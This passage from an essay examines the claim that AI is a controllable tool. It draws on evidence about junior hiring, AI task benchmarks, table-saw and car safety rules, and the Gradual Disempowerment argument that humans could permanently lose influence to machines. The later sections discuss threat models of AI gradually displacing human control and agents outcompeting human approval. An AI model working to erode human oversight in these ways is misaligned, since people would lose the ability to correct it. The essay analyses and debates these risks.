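Firms produced the gap mostly by hiring fewer young people, since the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Base pay hardly changed. Replacing workers this way is gentler than laying them off, which is what people usually picture, but it is also harder to see because people who were never hired don't appear in counts of layoffs.

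Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also examined whether AI replaces workers' labour or adds to it, using data from Anthropic on what people ask its chatbot Claude to do. In some occupations people mostly tell Claude to complete tasks, and in others they mostly use it to learn or to improve their own work. Young people's employment fell in the occupations where Claude was most used to complete tasks. Each standard deviation increase in such use was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points. Using Claude to learn or improve one's work was associated with flat or slightly rising employment, especially among workers over 40. The researchers suggest that AI may replace knowledge that people can write down and teach, which is most of what a graduate brings to a first job, while it complements what people learn only from experience.

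Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused any of this, and some of their own checks weaken the case. Young people's employment differed by about 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, but by only 9 after the researchers adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation with a college degree. The smaller gap is hard to interpret, because something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt graduates, or AI may have hurt them because it does the kind of work they learned at college. The exposed occupations had also boomed early in the pandemic, so some of the later decline was a return to normal, though it continued well past that point. Between 2022 and 2024, a large government survey showed a gap of only 2 points where the ADP data showed 13.

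Remote work could explain part of the decline. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that it is too early to blame AI, because the occupations most exposed to it are largely those that can be done from home. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025, comparing occupations, regions and firms with more and less exposure to AI and to remote work. The fall in early-career workers' share of new hires was more closely linked to remote work than to AI, according to the University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI*.

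Remote work is a plausible explanation for the decline in junior hiring. Young employees need more supervision and learn a great deal by sitting near experienced colleagues, as The Irish Times' *What if remote working, not AI, is to blame* (2026) points out, so they are worth less to a firm whose staff work from home. The timing also fits, as Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. A study by the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work and no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026).

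Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested this explanation on their own data. Accounting for remote work reduced the 18-point difference only to about 15 points, and young people's employment had also grown more slowly in exposed jobs that nobody can do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. When they copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a smaller share of young people among new hires. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead of payrolls, and the two teams defined junior workers differently. The two causes may also work together. Forked Lightning argues that remote work turned office tasks into separate written assignments, which made them easier to give to a machine.

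The evidence does not yet show how much of the gap is due to AI. Even if AI caused all of it, the loss would have affected an age group that makes up less than a tenth of the workers in the ADP data. This gives some support to premise 5 for people starting out in certain jobs, but none yet for workers in general. Firms expect AI to replace somewhat more jobs in future. Burleigh cites a survey in which 44% of American finance chiefs planned some AI-related job cuts in 2026, but the planned cuts came to only 0.4% of jobs, or about 502,000.

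Employment may have held up because AI still could not do whole jobs. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, a test of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. A typical project had taken a person many hours. Reviewers compared the AI's files with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would have accepted the AI's work. The best AI agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. Many of the others had missing or damaged files, or parts that did not match.

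Systems have improved quickly since then, so 2.5% is not a fair estimate of what AI can do in late 2026. The test also leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team. But it still shows that systems can do many of a project's individual steps well and fail to complete the project.

### Work as oversight

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, which includes specifying what it should do. They compare this with the change in manual work. Most people worked with their hands before the Industrial Revolution, but factory workers today spend much of their time monitoring assembly lines, programming robots, checking quality and dealing with breakdowns. Specifying a task exactly is harder than it sounds, as anyone who has hired an outside firm to write software knows.

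They add that a task loses much of its market value once machines do it cheaply, so people move on to whatever remains scarce. Machines might one day do everything that people do now without making human labour superfluous, because people would be doing other work. Korinek and Suh would probably reply that the new jobs are new combinations of old abilities. Writing instructions for a chatbot is a recent occupation, but it consists of deciding what one wants, putting it into words, reading the answer and judging it. If machines can do each of these, they can also do the job that combines them.

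The study by Demirer and colleagues supports the prediction so far, since programmers still had to review what their AI agents wrote. But the prediction is about the share of work that goes to oversight, so it could hold even if the total amount of work for people fell. Suppose a firm has 100 employees, 10 of whom check machines. If it later has 40 employees and 30 of them check machines, oversight has gone from 10% of its jobs to 75%, but the firm employs 60 fewer people. Narayanan and Kapoor would be right about that firm, but people who had feared job losses there would also be right.

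The number of people firms employ to oversee AI also depends on how closely they want to supervise it, and supervision costs money. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that letting AI complete larger tasks from end to end will be "an ever-present temptation", and they want regulation to help firms resist it.

Oversight also requires people who know the work well enough to notice when a machine gets it wrong. Lawyers and programmers have usually learned this by spending their first years on routine tasks that someone senior then checked. These are the tasks AI seems to do best, and hiring of young people has fallen most where firms use it to complete them. A firm that stops hiring young people saves on wages immediately, but in fifteen years it may struggle to find anyone experienced enough to check the machine's work.

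## Whether machines under human control can still be feared

Premise 5 of the tool argument is that people need not fear what is under human control. A table saw is enough to test this premise. The owner switches the blade on and off, and it cuts whatever he pushes into it, including his thumb.

### When fear is reasonable

"Fear" can mean a feeling or a judgement. A woodworker with thirty years' experience may feel calm beside a running saw, and a nervous passenger may grip the armrest throughout a safe flight, but neither feeling changes the risk. Premise 5 has to be about the judgement, since nobody can argue a person out of a racing pulse. It is reasonable to fear something if the harm it could do is likely enough, serious enough and hard enough to undo that a sensible person would take precautions.

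A hammer often hits a thumb, but the thumb heals. A nuclear missile is very unlikely to explode over a city in any given year, but it could kill hundreds of thousands of people, and nobody could undo that. It can therefore be reasonable to fear the missile much more than the hammer.

*Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a proposal by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, reports that about 30,000 people in the United States went to an emergency department in 2021 after touching a table saw's blade, or about one for every 335 saws in use. A closer study of injuries in 2017 counted about 2,800 amputations, or one for every 2,900 saws. If that risk stayed the same for 20 years, about one saw in 150 would cause an amputation. A woodworker who keeps his fingers well away from the blade is acting on a reasonable fear, even if he feels calm.

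People also act together to limit things they fear, even when those things are under human control. Many countries restrict who may own a gun, though a gun rarely fires unless somebody pulls the trigger. Governments have negotiated treaties to limit nuclear missiles, which people fear largely because they would work as ordered. Better control can even make fear of a weapon more reasonable, because a rifle that shoots exactly where a soldier aims is more dangerous to his target than one that often misses.

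### How rules made cars safer

An estimated 36,640 people died in crashes on American roads in 2025, 6.7% fewer than in 2024, according to *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency. The fall appears to have continued in the first quarter of 2026, with about 7,770 deaths, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026).

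A defender of the tool argument might reply that a car is not under control when it skids on ice or its driver is too drunk to brake. This is fair for many crashes. But those cars are then exceptions to premise 2, which says that machines stronger or faster than people have stayed under control. The defender can avoid this only by counting the cars as under control, which makes them exceptions to premise 5.

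Cars have nevertheless become much safer per mile. FHWA's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), a table from the federal highway agency, records 36 deaths in 1900, when Americans drove about 100 million miles. In 2025 there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, 97% fewer than in 1900. Yet about a thousand times as many people died, because Americans drove about 33,000 times as far. A machine can become far less dangerous per use and still do more harm overall.

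Some of the improvement came from federal rules on features such as seat belts, airbags and brakes. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that these rules prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, including about 40,000 in 2019. On that estimate, more than twice as many people would have died in crashes that year without the rules. The agency is judging its own work, and carmakers would probably have added some of these features anyway. But even if the true number is half as large, the rules prevented more than 430,000 deaths, and people did not have to give up cars.

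Table saws have a less encouraging record. Since 2010 a voluntary industry standard has required new saws to come with an improved blade guard, but CPSC found no discernible fall in injuries between 2010 and 2021. One reason seems to be that users can make the saw less safe by removing the guard, which they do to see better or to make certain cuts. In an industry analysis of 299 accidents, 35% involved saws with the improved guard, and more than half of those users had removed it.

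A different design depends much less on what the user does, because the saw can detect a finger touching the blade and stop the blade almost at once. When the regulator's staff pushed a test finger into the blades of two such saws at a metre a second, the cuts were less than 3 millimetres deep. The regulator proposed to require this level of protection on all new table saws. It estimated that the rule would prevent or lessen about 49,000 injuries a year, including those treated outside emergency departments, with net benefits of at least $1.28 billion.

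CPSC (2025) withdrew the proposed rule 22 years after people associated with SawStop, which makes saws of this kind, had asked for one. CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, objected to rules that reduce consumers' choice or give foreign competitors an unfair advantage. He had some reason to worry about competition, because SawStop's patents had already kept a rival saw off the American market. But users can still buy a new saw without this protection.

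Cars give the tool argument some support, because they show that people can live with a machine that isn't harmless and that rules and design can greatly reduce the harm. But fear helped bring about those rules. Congress passed the law behind the federal standards in 1966, after a public outcry about dangerous cars. If people had accepted that they need not fear a machine controlled by a driver, they would have had less reason to demand seat belts.

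### Whose control?

The woodworker and the driver at least control the machines that may hurt them. "Humans control it" would also be true of a machine that somebody else controls. That person might be the user, the owner or the maker, and the public may have some control through its laws:

| | Hammer | Rental car | AI agent at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Directs every blow | Steers and brakes | Gives it a task |
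| Owner or employer | Is usually the user | Decides who may drive it | Decides what it may do and who checks it |
| Maker | Has no say after the sale | May change its software | Can change or withdraw the model |
| Public | Rarely needs to step in | Sets speed limits and safety standards | Can regulate all of them |

The person holding a hammer mostly controls it. This helps to explain why "people control their tools" sounds reassuring, since each listener imagines being the person in control. But an office worker doesn't control the AI agent that an employer uses to rank staff for redundancy, and may have good reason to fear it even if it follows the employer's instructions perfectly.

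The literary scholar C. S. Lewis made a similar point about technology in general in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is a power that some people have over others, with nature as the instrument. His examples were the aeroplane, the radio and contraceptives. Paying to fly does not make a person powerful, just as paying someone to carry him would not make him strong. Those who make, own or sell aeroplanes, or decide who may buy them, can refuse to let him fly. Other people can also use aeroplanes to bomb him and radio to target him with propaganda. Contraceptives give living people power over later generations by helping them decide who will be born.

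Lewis thought that any new power over nature would also be a power over people, even if its owners behaved well. His greatest fear was that a few planners would one day be able to shape the minds of everyone born after them.

His point applies better to some inventions than to others. Hammers give nobody much power over their neighbours, because the neighbours can get hammers too. Radio lets a government spread propaganda, but a cheap receiver lets people hear foreign stations. How much power an invention gives some people over others depends on how easily they can keep it to themselves. It also depends on whether they need the others, since people usually treat someone better if they need that person's help.

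### From lost labour to lost influence

If machines made most people's help unnecessary, this reason for treating them well would disappear. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, developed this thought into an argument about whole societies. It has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
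2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because they need people's work and thought.
3. Machines that replace people's work and thought weaken both of these influences.
4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread to the rest. For instance, a company can use its wealth to influence the law.
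6. People could therefore lose their influence over all of them, perhaps for good.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the replacement argument's contrast between narrow tools and general machines, and ask what would happen to people's influence if machines did most of the work. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend.

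Governments need people too, above all for taxes. Suppose a government raises $80 billion a year from workers and $20 billion from companies. If bad schools reduce what it collects from workers by 10%, it loses $8 billion, or 8% of its revenue. Now suppose machines do most of the work, so that workers pay $10 billion and the machines' owners pay $190 billion. The same 10% fall costs the government only $1 billion, or 0.5% of its revenue. The government is now richer and could easily pay for better schools, but it loses far less by neglecting them.

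A ruler needs people to carry out orders. Police officers and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler who expects them to refuse may never give the order. Armed robots that did whatever the ruler told them would remove this check. The robots would be dangerous to the crowd because they were under control, which is almost the reverse of premise 5.

The conclusion holds even if every machine does exactly what its owner asks. Employers could still need fewer workers, and officials could have less reason to listen to the public. People would not necessarily become poor. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have less and less say, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to get even necessities because machines outbid them for land and energy.

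*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* singles out for praise the related argument that a very harmful culture might survive for much longer if machines could do the work and spread its ideas. In the past, ideas that ruined the people who held them tended to die out with those people, so successful cultures had to leave people able to work and raise families.

### Does influence depend on being needed?

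Step 2 is open to doubt, because being needed has often brought people very little influence. Slaveholders depended on their slaves' labour but used violence to stop them from withholding it. Workers gain influence from being needed only if they can refuse to work. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that even slaveholders had a reason to keep their slaves alive, but this means that being needed protects people from the worst treatment without ensuring that they are treated fairly.

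People can also have influence without being needed for their work. Retired people in democracies vote in large numbers and often defend their pensions successfully. Families and governments care for people who will never be able to work. These are good but not conclusive reasons to think that affection, law and the vote could protect people if machines took their jobs. Pensioners today live among workers who love them and expect to grow old themselves, and no country has yet tried to maintain these protections when hardly anybody works.

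*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, relies on these political protections. It argues that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments could tax AI and pay those who lose their jobs. But *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that people could keep their votes while the real decisions were made elsewhere. Each time an institution bypasses human judgment to save time or money, people get less practice at judging, until they no longer know enough to challenge the machines. This is plausible, since Lisanne Bainbridge noticed the same loss of skill in plant operators, but nobody has shown that it would happen to a whole electorate.

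Taxing AI could also make people more dependent on the state. According to Kulveit and colleagues, a government that pays its citizens from AI profits and no longer depends on their taxes gains power over them. They compare such a government to states funded by oil. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, makes the same comparison and concludes that governments should pass such taxes before they lose their incentive to help people.

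*Position* claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in how the country is run, so they are better examples of comfort without influence than of neglect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This supports the advice to pass laws early, but it also suggests that a government can get income from something other than labour without its people losing their influence.

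Property might protect people as well. Someone who owned shares in the companies that own the machines could live on the profits and vote at shareholders' meetings. But many people own few shares or none, and property is only as secure as the courts and police that enforce it. Kulveit and colleagues also cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning wealth is not enough to keep power when the economy changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy was in a very strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but it still lost power to factory owners. Most aristocrats did not become destitute, though, so this is a better example of relative than of absolute disempowerment.

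### Whether people would still be in charge

Another objection is that the owners and officials would still be human, so the argument describes some people gaining power over others, as Lewis feared, rather than humanity losing control to machines. This seems right, at least about the early stages. But for a worker with no income and no say, it may make little practical difference whether a few owners or a network of programs made the decision.

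Whether humans control the machines matters for what happens later, because human rulers grow old, quarrel with one another and sometimes change their minds. Kulveit and colleagues think that competition could leave even the owners with little real choice, much as Gwern expected agents to outcompete tools that wait for approval. An owner could still legally overrule her machines, but she would lose money each time she did. This argument is most plausible where competition is fierce. An owner with no serious rivals could afford to keep control, although the public would then have more reason to fear the owner.

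### Whether people could reverse it

Petr Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts in *Why do we need social singularity* that people would let any of this happen without resisting. He argues that such scenarios include the processes that make matters worse but leave out those that would slow them down. People who see a threat form movements, demand new laws and fight over them. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door that people may decide not to go through.

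Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect those who resist to lose out to those who don't. A country that gave up the profits of AI to protect its citizens' influence might fall behind one that did not. Jedlička is right that this outcome isn't inevitable, but his alternative is not very comforting. He expects the prospect of very advanced AI to cause serious social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

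*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from permanent disempowerment, in which people have lost their influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. A parliament that let machines draft its laws for ten years would have lost some influence, but it could recover if it still had people able to write laws and the power to switch back. If nobody could still do the work and the country could not function without the machines, parliament's right to switch back would be of little use. Butler's fearful writer had already described this kind of dependence on steam engines.

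Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a permanent loss is. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who gave a 50% chance that people would gradually give up control to machines and then die out, but this is one person's guess. The payroll records described earlier show total employment still growing in mid-2026, so step 3 has not gone far. But the harm would be enormous and, by definition, irreversible, so even a fairly small chance would justify some precautions by the test that applies to missiles and table saws.

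Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing income from AI, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and tracking how many major company decisions AI makes. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs, the more companies will try to get round it.

Precautions may also be easier to win early. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi points out that people have some power over those above them because they can refuse to work, but only while their work is needed. *Who's in Charge* (2026) expects people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI working alone. During that first period, employers would still need the people in those teams, who could bargain for everyone. But those workers might also be earning more than ever and have little reason to strike for the colleagues they had replaced.
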